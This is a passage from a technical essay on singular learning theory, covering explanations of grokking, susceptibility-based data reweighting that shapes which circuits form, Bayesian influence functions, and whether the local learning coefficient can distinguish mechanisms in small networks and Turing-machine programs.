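This led them to predict that a network could lose its ability to generalise. They trained transformers on all the sums modulo 113 and then continued training them on a smaller subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining sums fell sharply to almost zero. The drop came at nearly the same size for every strength of weight decay, as they had predicted. They also expected that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six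 settled at intermediate accuracy.

These are impressive predictions, but the learning coefficient $\lambda$ also implies a critical data set size. If memorising adds about one unit to $\lambda$ per example and the trigonometric solution adds about $8p$ in total, the two are equal at $8p$ examples, or about 900 for $p = 113$. Varma and colleagues put the critical size somewhat below 1,500. The comparison is rough, since Panickssery and Vaintrob used different networks and much smaller moduli, but it shows that the loss of generalisation on small data sets does not favour an explanation based on efficiency over one based on degeneracy.

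Weight decay has a much clearer effect on the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports the following results for addition modulo 97, with ten runs at each setting.

| Weight decay | Runs that grokked | Mean step at which they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2.0 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5.0 | 0 | – |

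A simple calculation comes close to the delays in the middle of this range. With learning rate $\eta$, weight decay on its own shrinks the squared norm by a factor of about $e^{-2\eta\kappa}$ per step. If the network has to shrink from the squared norm $V_{\text{mem}}$ of the memorising solution to the squared norm $V_{\text{gen}}$ of the generalising one, this takes

$$\frac{1}{2\eta\kappa}\log\frac{V_{\text{mem}}}{V_{\text{gen}}}$$

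steps. With the measured norms, the result is 9,700 steps at a weight decay of 0.1 and 1,140 at 1.0. The observed delays after memorising were about 12,100 and 990.

*First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) derives the same inverse dependence of the delay on weight decay and learning rate. Its predicted exponential decay closely fitted 39 training runs, but the decay was only about a quarter as fast as expected for plain SGD. The learning coefficients of the two solutions do not depend on weight decay, so they cannot explain why raising it from 0.1 to 1.0 makes grokking six times faster.

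Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, suggests how degeneracy could still play a part. In a linear model with more weights than the data can determine, the weights can move in some directions without changing any training predictions. Only weight decay moves the weights along these flat directions, so they drift slowly, at a speed set by the weight decay. This improves predictions on new data while the training loss stays level. Kim solved the linear case exactly and found that the grokking delay in modular addition followed the same scaling.

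### From lazy to feature learning

Grokking can also happen without weight decay, which Varma and colleagues call the biggest limitation of their explanation. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, trained a network with one hidden layer on modular addition by plain gradient descent, with no weight decay. The network grokked even though the norm of its weights increased.

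They attribute the delay to lazy training, in which a network fits the data while its weights stay so close to their starting values $w_0$ that

$$f(x,w) \approx f(x,w_0) + \nabla_w f(x,w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

The network then behaves like a linear model whose features are the random ones it started with. If these features suit the task poorly, the network can fit the training examples but not generalise. It generalises only once the weights have moved far enough to change the features, which may happen long after the training loss has fallen.

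To test this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied the network's output by a constant $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, so training is lazier. Raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay, both on a simple polynomial task and on handwritten digits. Lowering it also nearly eliminated the delay in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), changing only the size of the initial weights moved networks between grokking and steady learning, with the same data, architecture and regularisation.

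Grokking also depends on the amount of data. To learn a quadratic function of $N$ inputs, a lazy network needs a number of examples proportional to $N^2$, while a network that learns features needs a number roughly proportional to $N$. Grokking occurs between these two amounts. With fewer examples the network never generalises, and with more it generalises without the delay.

This account does not cover every case of delayed generalisation. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) cites several models with fixed features that generalise late, including ridge regression trained by gradient descent with weight decay. But Gromov reports that networks with random, fixed features do not grok modular arithmetic, so that task seems to require learning new features.

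Laziness and weight decay may also work together. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training with weight decay as a fast approach to the lazy solution, then a slow drift that reduces the norm while the network still fits the data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that weight decay may push a network out of the lazy regime. According to *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), the causal role of the norm remains unclear.

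### Where the predictions differ

| Change to the experiment | Lower learning coefficient | Circuit efficiency | Lazy to feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove weight decay | Same preference for generalising | No preference, unless something else penalises large weights | Delay remains if training starts lazy |
| Reduce the scale of the output | Same preference, no prediction about the delay | No clear prediction | Delay shrinks or disappears |
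| Cut the training set after the network generalises | Return to memorising below a critical size | Return to memorising below a critical size | No clear prediction |

The evidence on the timing of grokking favours the rival accounts. Experimenters can lengthen or shorten the delay by changing the weight decay or the output scale, and nobody has done the same by changing the learning coefficient. But Kumar and colleagues do not predict exactly when the switch happens, and the formulas based on weight decay do not apply to training without it.

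Norm and $\lambda$ usually favour the same solution, so it is still unclear which of them determines the outcome. Cutting the training set without weight decay might separate the two explanations. The posterior would still shift back to memorising, while the efficiency account gives no reason to expect a change unless some other process penalises large weights. However, a network that already fits the remaining examples has almost no gradient, so it might stay where it is even if the posterior strongly favoured memorising. A clearer test would compare two circuits, one with the smaller norm and the other with the lower $\lambda$.

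Weight decay could also affect whether the regression transformers keep a general solution. Varma and colleagues mention related work on classification, in which transformers trained without weight decay learned to use the examples in their input but later relied on memorised labels instead. With weight decay, the ability to use the examples stayed strong. Varma and colleagues suspect that the general method survives because it is more efficient. If so, weight decay should help ridge regression survive at task diversities where the model would otherwise specialise. Carroll and colleagues trained without weight decay, so their runs do not test this prediction.

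## Changing the training data to change which circuit forms

Most experiments on the learning coefficient have tracked it during training while looking for changes in circuits. A stronger test would be to change the geometry of the loss landscape and see whether a different circuit forms. Giving some training examples more weight changes this geometry, because the loss is an average over examples. Researchers at Timaeus choose which examples to reweight using a quantity called susceptibility. In physics, a susceptibility describes how strongly a system responds to a small outside influence, for example how much a metal's magnetisation changes in a weak magnetic field.

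### Defining susceptibility

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, define the susceptibility of a network component as follows:

1. Choose a component, such as an attention head, with trained weights $v^*$. Freeze all the other weights at their trained values $u^*$, and consider the excess loss when only the component's weights vary:

$$\phi(v) = L(u^*, v) - L(u^*, v^*).$$

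2. Mix a small proportion $h$ of some other distribution $q'$ into the data distribution $q$, so that the data now come from $(1-h)\,q + h\,q'$. The new distribution could be computer code, or a single token in a single context.

3. Measure how fast the average of $\phi$ over the local posterior changes as $h$ rises from zero:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d}{dh}\langle\phi\rangle_h\Big|_{h=0}.$$

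The local posterior is the distribution that the LLC sampler draws from, and $n\beta$ has the same meaning as before.

Measuring this might seem to require sampling again with the new data. It does not, because the mixture only adds $h\,\Delta L$ to the loss, where $\Delta L(w)$ is the loss on the new distribution minus the loss on the old one. The posterior weight of each setting is then multiplied by $e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L(w)}$, which gives

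$$\langle\phi\rangle_h = \frac{\langle\phi\, e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L}\rangle}{\langle e^{-n\beta h\,\Delta L}\rangle}.$$

The averages on the right use the original data only. Differentiating at $h = 0$ and dividing by $n\beta$ leaves

$$\chi = -\big(\langle\phi\,\Delta L\rangle - \langle\phi\rangle\langle\Delta L\rangle\big) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\phi, \Delta L).$$

Without retraining the network, a researcher can run the usual sampler on one component, record the component's excess loss and the loss on each token of interest at every step, and then calculate the covariance. The same samples work for any number of tokens, but each component needs its own set.

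For a single token, $\Delta L$ is the loss on that token minus the average loss. If a head's susceptibility for the token is negative, perturbing the head in ways that raise the overall loss also tends to make the token less likely. Baker and colleagues say that such a head expresses the token, and that a head with positive susceptibility suppresses it.

A component with a single weight shows what the sign can and cannot establish. Let the average loss be $v^2/2$ and the loss on one token be $kv^2/2$. Ignoring the pull towards the trained weights, the susceptibility is

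$$\chi = -\frac{k-1}{2(n\beta)^2}.$$

It is negative if the token depends on the weight more than the average token does. If $k$ is 0.5, it is positive, even though damaging the weight still makes the token less likely. "Suppression" may therefore simply mean that a head matters less than usual for a token.

Multiplying the average of $\phi$ by $n\beta$ gives the estimate of the component's refined LLC, so Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. This is only roughly true. When the data change, so does the loss used to measure the LLC, and the full rate of change of the estimate is

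$$\frac{d\hat\lambda}{dh} = (n\beta)^2\chi + n\beta\,\langle\Delta L(w) - \Delta L(w^*)\rangle.$$

In the one-weight example, the two terms cancel exactly because the coefficient is 1/2 regardless of the curvature. A token can have a large susceptibility without affecting the degeneracy of the solution.

### Recovering known circuits

Baker and colleagues tested the method on the small two-layer language model in which Hoogland and colleagues had found five stages of training. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, including code and legal documents, and measured every head's susceptibility to every token. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer's results to find the combinations of heads whose susceptibilities vary together most strongly.

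The first component accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second. All the heads contributed to it about equally, and it mainly separated tokens that begin a word from tokens that end one. The second component accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent, but it distinguished the induction circuit from the other heads. Its loadings were positive on the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the two induction heads, and negative on the other eleven. It also contrasted repeated sequences with word endings.

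This closely matches the roles that Wang and colleagues had found by removing heads. If the signs of the loadings were random, the chance of a match in both layers would be about 1 in 16,000. The same pattern appeared in all four training runs. The third component matched known circuits less well. It had positive loadings on three heads that close brackets, but also on two others.

The researchers already knew the induction circuit, so the result shows that susceptibilities can recover a known circuit, but not that someone could have found it using susceptibilities alone. Susceptibilities also barely correlated with how removing a head changed each token's loss, so they contain information that removal experiments miss, but it is harder to say what a particular value means for the network's computation.

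The sampling settings add some uncertainty. The follow-up study, *Embryology of a Language Model*, reports $n\beta = 30$ and a pull of $\gamma = 300$, the same as in the first study. At these settings, the pull restricts the samples more than the loss does in any direction where the loss has curvature below 10.

### Pictures of a developing model

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows the same model through training. The researchers give each of 260,000 tokens a list of 16 susceptibilities, one per head, and plot the tokens in two dimensions using UMAP, which tries to keep points together if they are close in the original 16 dimensions. By the end of training, the points form a long, thin shape that the researchers call a "rainbow serpent", with different kinds of token in different parts of its body.

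The shape thickens as the induction circuit forms, because repeated sequences move away from other tokens. This change can also be measured without the picture. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second principal component's share of the variation among repeated tokens rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent.

The picture also contained an unexpected "spacing fin" of spaces and line breaks that follow other spaces. Tokens further out along the fin tend to have more spaces before them. The researchers suggest that the model has learned to count spaces, perhaps using many heads, but they have not found a mechanism.

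Pictures like this can mislead because UMAP distorts large distances and tends to spread points evenly. It can split a continuous cloud into separate islands or make a dense group look large. The researchers repeated the projection with neighbourhoods ranging from 15 points to the equivalent of about 8,000, and dismissed any feature that did not appear every time. The fin appeared every time, but it is invisible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens sit in a dense cluster near the centre. The remaining components each explain at most about 0.3 per cent of the variation.

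The susceptibilities themselves are better evidence for the fin, because their averages shift steadily as the number of preceding spaces increases. This shows that the heads respond differently to long runs of spaces, but not that a circuit counts them, since a space also becomes easier to predict after many others. The fin appeared in all four training runs, though in two of them it never separated from the main body during training.

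*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) extends the measurements to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters. Susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens formed clusters corresponding to hundreds of patterns, such as the starts of sentences and particular kinds of mathematical notation. These are again patterns in how the model responds to text, and most have no known circuit.

### Speeding up and preventing the induction circuit

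If susceptibilities predict how a small change in the data affects each component, one can also work backwards from a desired effect to a change in the data. Wang and Murfet call this patterning. Let $\chi$ be the table of susceptibilities, with a row for each component and a column for each token. A small change $dh$ in the weights of the tokens should change the components' averages $\mu$ by

$$d\mu = \chi\,dh,$$

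apart from a constant factor. For a desired change $d\mu$, the smallest suitable change in the data is

$$dh = \chi^{+}d\mu,$$

where $\chi^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix is not square. With 16 heads and millions of tokens, many changes to the data have the same predicted effect, and the pseudoinverse selects the smallest. If the target is one of the principal components, the answer is simply to reweight tokens according to their scores on that component.

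Wang and Murfet applied this to the induction circuit and the second component. They multiplied a token's loss by a factor $a$ if its score was below $-2$, left the loss unchanged if the score was above 0, and interpolated in between. Tokens with strongly negative scores were mostly parts of repeated sequences. They trained four new models for each value of $a$.

| Factor $a$ | Induction heads | Second component's share of variation (one run each) |
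|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none formed | 0.98% |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed earlier | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed earlier, often three | 2.16% |

Raising the factor also made the heads attend more strongly to the correct earlier token. Previous-token heads, the other half of the circuit, followed a similar pattern. With a factor of 0, the heads' susceptibilities to repeated sequences were about a tenth of their normal size.

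A factor of 0 also changed susceptibilities to word parts, word endings, numbers and opening brackets, so the effect extended beyond the induction circuit. On ordinary text, the unmodified models had the lowest loss and those with a factor of 0 had the highest. Collecting the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion forward passes, roughly 500 times the compute needed to train the model once. The susceptibilities covered only enough data for about 4,000 training steps, so the new models trained on the same text several times, for about 20,000 steps in total.

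The only control was the unmodified model. Reweighting the same number of randomly chosen tokens would have shown how much of the speed-up comes from a larger overall loss. A comparison with a simple rule that reweights every repeated pair of tokens would also help. An induction head is useful only for text that repeats, so anyone who knows this would expect it not to form if repeated tokens contributed nothing to the loss. The experiment shows that susceptibilities find the relevant tokens when they are computed on a model that has already formed the circuit.

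Wang and Murfet also edited the data by hand. When they replaced long runs of spaces with single spaces, the spacing fin smeared out. When they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a similar fin for brackets appeared. The second result is hard to interpret because the new model's picture was made with the modified text and the original model's with ordinary text. The original model might also have produced a bracket fin if it had processed the same long runs.

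### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The second main experiment is more ambitious because it aims to choose between the nesting and counting rules for brackets, which fit the training data equally well. Wang and Murfet's training set had 200,000 strings of up to 40 brackets, half properly nested and half with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It excluded strings such as ")(", which only the counting rule accepts, so a network's accuracy on these strings shows which rule it uses.

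For a Bayesian learner, two solutions with equal loss compete through their learning coefficients. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise the coefficient of one rule relative to the other. Let $\chi^N$ and $\chi^E$ be the susceptibilities of the whole network to each string at a nesting solution and at a counting solution. If the two lists are uncorrelated and equally large, the pseudoinverse gives a simple recipe for favouring nesting:

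$$dh \propto \chi^E - \chi^N.$$

The researchers measured the susceptibilities of 1,024 strings in 30 existing networks and compared the three networks closest to each rule. Strings with a much higher susceptibility at the nesting solutions were typically "almost nested", meaning they would nest properly without two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". At the other extreme, many strings were "almost equal". Their numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two, and the running count of closing brackets was higher for much of the string. Some properly nested strings were just as extreme, but the researchers set them aside because they saw no clear pattern.

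They then generated about 19,000 new strings of each kind. In one training set, several copies of the almost-nested strings replaced 37 per cent of the other incorrectly formed strings, and in the other, copies of the almost-equal strings replaced 67 per cent. They trained 100 networks on each set and separately measured how the new data changed the LLCs of 15 existing networks.

| Training data | LLC of nesting solutions | LLC of counting solutions | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
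|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | Rose substantially | Hardly changed | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | Fell a lot | Fell less | 0.497 |

As predicted, adding the almost-nested strings raised the LLC of the nesting solutions, and all 100 new networks learned to count. This happened even though both rules classify every added string correctly.

The almost-equal strings were supposed to raise the LLC of the counting solutions. Instead the LLC fell everywhere, most of all for the nesting solutions. More networks did learn to check nesting, but the predicted mechanism was wrong. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for a theory of small changes. Another possible reason is that the susceptibility omits the second term in the rate of change of the LLC.

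The rise from 0.310 to 0.497 would be nearly three standard errors if the 100 networks were independent. But they came from only ten random initialisations, each combined with ten orderings of the data, so the real uncertainty may be larger.

The results do not look much like samples from a posterior. With 200,000 examples and equal loss, a difference of one in the learning coefficient changes the posterior odds between two rules by a factor of 200,000. On the original data, about a third of the networks learned nesting and two-thirds learned counting. Leaving constants aside, a posterior would produce that split only if the two coefficients differed by about 0.07. Training may favour the rule with the lower coefficient, but if so, the preference is far weaker than a Bayesian learner's.

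A more direct explanation also fits both outcomes. Reading from left to right, a network can reject a string as soon as the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones. This check depends on the order of the brackets, so a network that learns it has learned part of the nesting rule. An almost-nested string fails the check only at the end, where comparing the totals works just as well, while an almost-equal string often fails it early. Training on almost-nested strings should therefore favour counting, and training on almost-equal strings should favour tracking the order. This explanation has not been tested separately, but it does not require learning coefficients.

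### The influence of single examples

Susceptibilities relate data to a component of the network. A similar calculation relates one example to another. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, define the influence of training example $i$ on example $j$ as

$$\mathrm{BIF}(i,j) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w), \ell_j(w)\big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and the weights again come from the local posterior. A negative value means that giving $i$ more weight should reduce the loss on $j$.

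Statisticians have long used another formula for the same purpose:

$$\mathrm{IF}(i,j) = -\nabla\ell_j^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the total training loss. In a degenerate network $H$ has no inverse, so practitioners add a constant $\gamma$ to its diagonal. The Bayesian version avoids inverting anything.

Kreer and colleagues tested their predictions by retraining an image network many times on random subsets of its data, which is a fairer test than reweighting examples chosen to produce an effect. Their method predicted the resulting losses about as well as EK-FAC, a leading approximation to the older formula, doing slightly better on small data sets and slightly worse on large ones. It did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which they attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. On the largest Pythia models, their method was about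 a hundred times faster than EK-FAC for a small set of queries, but they did not check its answers by retraining because that would have taken too much compute.

In the image experiments, the simplest method multiplied the gradients of the two examples together. It predicted the results of retraining consistently worse than EK-FAC and the Bayesian method did, so information about curvature improves predictions. But EK-FAC uses only an approximate Hessian and did as well as the Bayesian method, so there is little sign that degeneracy beyond ordinary curvature matters for these predictions.

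Kreer and colleagues show that near a bowl-shaped minimum, the main term of their influence formula is the older formula, with the pull $\gamma$ as the added constant. For a susceptibility, the term that multiplies two gradients disappears, because a component's excess loss has no gradient at a minimum. The remaining terms depend on curvature and higher derivatives, so in that respect a susceptibility is a more geometric measurement than the influence of one example on another.

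### Influence that depends on timing

The older formula assigns each example a single influence, usually measured at the end of training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that influence should change between stages. Suppose that the posterior is split between two regions, with a share $\pi$ in the first. The covariance of two examples' losses then includes the term

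$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(\mu_{i1}-\mu_{i2})(\mu_{j1}-\mu_{j2}),$$

where $\mu_{i1}$ and $\mu_{i2}$ are the average losses on example $i$ in the two regions. This term is largest when the split is even, and for examples on which the regions disagree most. Influence should therefore peak at a transition, and it may also change sign.

Lee and colleagues tested this with a two-layer linear network that learns the features of eight living things. The network first separates animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then individual species. Training on a dog at first helped the network learn about a sparrow, since both are animals, but became harmful when the network began to separate mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog showed a similar change in its effect over training. In another experiment, they removed the dog for only 100 of the 10,000 training epochs. The effect on what the network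 learned about a cat was greatest around epoch 6,000, where the estimated influence also peaked.

These experiments confirm that timing matters, but they do not favour the Bayesian explanation. Lee and colleagues also derived the peaks and sign changes from the exact solutions for gradient descent in linear networks, which involve no posterior. Their sampler stayed close to a single checkpoint, so it is unlikely to have covered two competing regions. They also chose the sampler's settings partly by how well its results matched the retraining experiment, so the agreement is weaker evidence.

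The same researchers trained a Pythia-14M model and measured how strongly repeated sequences influenced one another. This influence rose sharply as the induction heads formed, shortly after the heads' scores had begun to rise. They also found that giving repeated sequences extra weight as the circuit was starting to form accelerated it much more than doing so earlier. The emphasised patterns were the same in both cases and only the timing differed, a control that the reweighting experiment lacked.

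### Whether the geometry is the cause

All these interventions change the geometry of the loss landscape, but they also change the gradients directly. Giving an example zero weight removes its contribution to the gradient from the first step, whatever happens to the learning coefficient. The timing result has a similar explanation. An induction head can use a repeated sequence only after an earlier head has recorded the previous tokens, so until then such examples may produce little useful gradient.

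Wang and Murfet regard their results as further evidence that SGD finds solutions the posterior favours. The bracket experiment supports this better, because they measured the LLCs and the direction of the gap between the rules matched the outcome for both changes to the data. But two matches in direction are weak evidence, especially since one of the changes affected the LLCs in an unexpected way. Every study of susceptibilities and influence described here has authors from Timaeus, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

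The bracket task is small enough for a more decisive experiment. Researchers could prepare many modified training sets and predict the outcome of each in two ways, from the change in the LLCs and from the gradients early in training. The most informative sets would be those where the two predictions disagree. Researchers could also vary the number of distinct strings while keeping the number of training steps fixed. If training behaves like sampling from a posterior, more strings should make the split between counting and nesting more lopsided, because at equal loss the posterior odds in favour of the rule with the lower LLC grow with the number of examples. If the early gradients decide the outcome, the split should depend mainly on which kinds of string are common and hardly at all on the number of distinct strings.

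## Whether local geometry can tell two algorithms apart

The nesting and counting rules for brackets give different answers for strings such as ")(", so a behavioural test can show which one a network uses. But a behavioural test can't separate two mechanisms that give the same output on every input. The local learning coefficient can sometimes separate them, because it depends on how the output responds when the weights change. However, it is a single number, and very different mechanisms can have the same value.

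### One function, two arrangements of weights

A network with a single tanh unit can fit the target $\tanh(x)$, and its learning coefficient is then 1. Suppose we give it a second unit that it does not need:

$$f(x) = a_1\tanh(b_1x) + a_2\tanh(b_2x).$$

In one solution, only the first unit contributes to the output. It has $a_1 = b_1 = 1$, while the second unit has output weight $a_2 = 0$ and an arbitrary input weight, such as $b_2 = 2$. In another solution, both units contribute. Each has an input weight of 1, and their output weights are nonzero and add up to 1, for instance one half each. The two solutions make identical predictions, but their mechanisms respond differently to removing the second unit. Its removal has no effect in the first solution, and halves the output in the second if the output weights are equal.

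To find $\lambda$ for the spare unit, set $a_1 = 1+p$, $b_1 = 1+q$ and $a_2 = r$, with $p$, $q$ and $r$ all small. Then

$$f(x) - \tanh(x) = p\tanh(x) + q\,x\tanh'(x) + r\tanh(b_2x) + \dots$$

Every omitted term contains $p$, $q$ or $r$ multiplied by another small quantity, so it does not affect the exponent. The three functions on the right have different shapes and cannot cancel one another, provided that $b_2$ is not 0, 1 or $-1$. The excess loss is the average squared difference, up to a constant factor, so it behaves like $p^2+q^2+r^2$. Each square contributes one half to $\lambda$ and the fourth weight, $b_2$, is free and contributes nothing, so $\lambda = 3/2$.

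For the shared solution, set $a_1 + a_2 = 1+u$, $b_1 = 1+q_1$ and $b_2 = 1+q_2$. Expanding around an input weight of 1 gives

$$f(x) - \tanh(x) = u\tanh(x) + v\,x\tanh'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}z\,x^2\tanh''(x) + \dots,$$

where $v = a_1q_1 + a_2q_2$ and $z = a_1q_1^2 + a_2q_2^2$. A little algebra shows that

$$z = \frac{v^2 + a_1a_2(q_1-q_2)^2}{a_1+a_2}.$$

The $v^2$ part is negligible beside $v$, which leaves a multiple of $t^2$, where $t = q_1 - q_2$. The next coefficient, $a_1q_1^3 + a_2q_2^3$, equals $(q_1+q_2)z - q_1q_2v$, and the later ones are also small multiples of $v$ and $z$. The excess loss therefore behaves like $u^2 + v^2 + t^4$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac14 = 5/4$. The free direction here moves output weight from one unit to the other.

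With output weights of one half, the output at $x = 1$ is wrong by 0.0032 when the input weights are 1.1 and 0.9, and by 0.0127 when they are 1.2 and 0.8. Doubling the gap between the input weights makes the error about four times as large and the squared error about 16 times as large, which is consistent with the fourth power. The two units' errors mostly cancel, so the input weights can differ more for the same output error than they could without the cancellation.

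A Bayesian learner therefore prefers the solutions that share the work, although both kinds make the same predictions. The preference is mild, because the posterior odds grow as $n^{1/4}$, which is 10 after 10,000 examples and about 32 after a million. The constants or the prior could easily outweigh that. The two sets of solutions also meet where $a_2 = 0$ and $b_2 = 1$, so a network could move from one to the other without changing its loss.

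The formula in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* provides an independent check. It covers solutions in which the spare units have zero output weights, and input weights that are either zero or the same as the useful unit's. With $k$ spare units, the formula adds terms of a sequence in order until they total $k$, using a fraction of the last term if necessary. The sequence is 1, 3, 5 and so on if the spare input weights are zero, and 2, 3, 4 and so on if they match the useful unit's. Each whole term adds one half to $\lambda$, and a fraction of a term adds that fraction of one half. One spare unit uses either all of the 1 or half of the 2, which raises $\lambda$ from 1 to $3/2$ or $5/4$ respectively, as before.

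Which arrangement has the lower $\lambda$ depends on how many spare units the network has. The two tie at nine, and above that the order reverses. With 100 spare units, the formula gives 6 for zero input weights and about 7.4 for matching ones. These values are upper bounds in general, but the smaller one equals the exact coefficient that Aoyagi had already found for tanh networks with one input.

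### Programs as points in a smooth space

Sharing work between two identical units is only a small difference in mechanism. Computer programs give clearer examples of different procedures that compute the same function, but a program is a string of discrete symbols, and a learning coefficient is defined on a continuous space. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) constructs such a space for Turing machines.

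A Turing machine moves along a tape of symbols and follows a table of instructions. For each combination of current symbol and state, the table lists the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. Clift and colleagues replaced each entry in the table with a probability distribution over the possible entries. In the resulting space of programs, an ordinary program is a point where every distribution puts all its probability on one entry, and the points around it are noisy versions of that program. A universal machine can run any program in the space, drawing a fresh sample whenever it consults an entry. The loss measures how well a noisy program predicts the correct final states.

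Their main example, called detectA, is to decide whether a string of As and Bs contains an A. With three symbols (including a blank) and two states, the table has six rows, and the space has 30 dimensions. A regular model of that size would have $\lambda = 15$. Clift and colleagues obtained estimates between 3.2 and 8.1, which they describe as rough. They also proved that $\lambda$ is at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(M+N)\,c,$$

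where $M$ and $N$ are the numbers of states and symbols available, and $c$ is the smallest product of states and symbols that any correct program uses. A problem with a short solution must therefore have a fairly low learning coefficient.

Murfet and Troiani went further and related the geometry around a program to what happens inside it. Let $w_i$ be the small probability of a particular misreading, such as reading "reject" where one entry says "accept". Let $g_i(x)$ be the number of places in the run on input $x$ where a single such misreading would make the final answer wrong. To first order, the probability of a wrong answer is

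$$P(\text{wrong} \mid x, w) \approx \sum_i g_i(x)\,w_i.$$

They mix a little random error into both the target and the model's output. The excess loss then stays within constant factors of the squared probability of a wrong answer, averaged over inputs:

$$H(w) \approx \sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}_x\left[g_i(x)g_j(x)\right]w_iw_j.$$

Two misreadings interact in this formula only if both can cause failures on the same inputs. The higher terms of the expansion depend in the same way on combinations of several misreadings. Murfet and Troiani call these combinations error syndromes, a term from the theory of error-correcting codes. Every coefficient in the expansion of $H$ thus describes how errors spread through the program.

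Some kinds of program structure have a visible effect on this expansion. Suppose that a program still gives the right answer after any $C$ misreadings. A wrong answer then needs at least $C+1$ of them, so its probability has order $C+1$ in the $w_i$, and $H$ has order $2(C+1)$. With $d$ possible misreadings, this gives

$$\lambda \le \frac{d}{2(C+1)}.$$

The result applies only to a chosen set of misreadings, because no later step can correct an error in the final state.

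Murfet and Troiani worked through one program for detectA, running it for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. For 24 of the 30 possible misreadings, a single error never changes the answer. If only those 24 can occur, $\lambda$ is at most 6, half the value for a regular model with 24 parameters. Of the other six, three cause failures only on the string BA, so together they add only one direction in which the loss curves upward. There are four such directions in total, out of 30.

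A program's control flow can also affect the geometry. If a program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each with a separate routine, an error in one routine cannot affect inputs that go to the other. The corresponding products $g_i(x)g_j(x)$ are therefore all zero, which leaves blocks of zeros in the Hessian.

Among correct programs, the posterior eventually favours the one with the lowest $\lambda$. Murfet and Troiani call this view structural Bayesianism, because the learner's preference depends on a program's internal structure as well as its output. They add that smaller terms in the free energy may matter a good deal for programs.

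### What a single number leaves out

Different mechanisms can easily have the same $\lambda$. In the tanh network, the second unit also contributes nothing to the output if its input weight $b_2$ is zero and its output weight $a_2$ is not. The loss then rises quadratically with $b_2$ instead of $a_2$, and $\lambda$ is again $3/2$, so it does not distinguish this case from the one where only the output weight is zero.

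Murfet and Troiani compare two machines for detectA, one written in the natural way and the other found by an automated search. The natural one stops moving once it has found an A, while the other moves left and writes over what it reads. When the only possible error is failing to accept on finding an A, both machines have $\lambda = 1/2$. This is weak evidence that their local geometry is the same, since any loss with some curvature in a single direction gives $1/2$. But a single error of this kind also causes the same failures in both machines on all six strings, so the curvature is identical too.

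A difference in $\lambda$ also need not mean a difference in algorithm, because the spare and shared tanh networks arguably use the same algorithm with different amounts of redundancy.

It is safer to interpret $\lambda$ as a description length. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, connect it with the Solomonoff distribution $M$, a classic formal account of simplicity. This distribution gives a string of data a high probability if many short programs produce it, with a program of $\ell$ bits counting for $2^{-\ell}$. They prove that, for data $X^n$ and a suitable computable model,

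$$-\log M(X^n) \le F_n + C,$$

where $F_n$ is the model's free energy and $C$ does not depend on $n$ or on the data. The proof constructs a single program that picks random weights and generates data from them. At step $t$ it needs the weights only to a precision of about $1/t^2$. Because the sum of $1/t^2$ over all steps is finite, the rounding changes the probability of any data set by a factor of at most about 5.2, however long the data.

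Under Watanabe's conditions, the free energy contains the term $\lambda\log n$, which is roughly the amount of information needed to specify the weights as precisely as $n$ examples require. Two quite different algorithms can have the same $\lambda$, just as two quite different files can compress to the same size.

The value also depends on the machine that runs the program. Murfet and Troiani imagine a universal machine that recognises part of a program, skips it and looks up the answer in a table. The structure of the skipped part then has no effect on the geometry. They doubt that any program has one natural geometry, and they expect most other ways of making programs continuous to lack a precise link between geometry and computation. This matters for neural networks because their designers did not choose the weights so that small changes would correspond to meaningful errors. Murfet and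 Troiani present the extension to networks as a hypothesis.

Much of the structure in the examples is visible in the full expansion of the loss but not in $\lambda$. The blocks of zeros are a property of the whole Hessian, and a program without separate routines could have the same $\lambda$. Researchers therefore need more detailed measurements to identify a mechanism, such as susceptibilities, which give a separate value for each component and each token.

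### Using degeneracy to take networks apart

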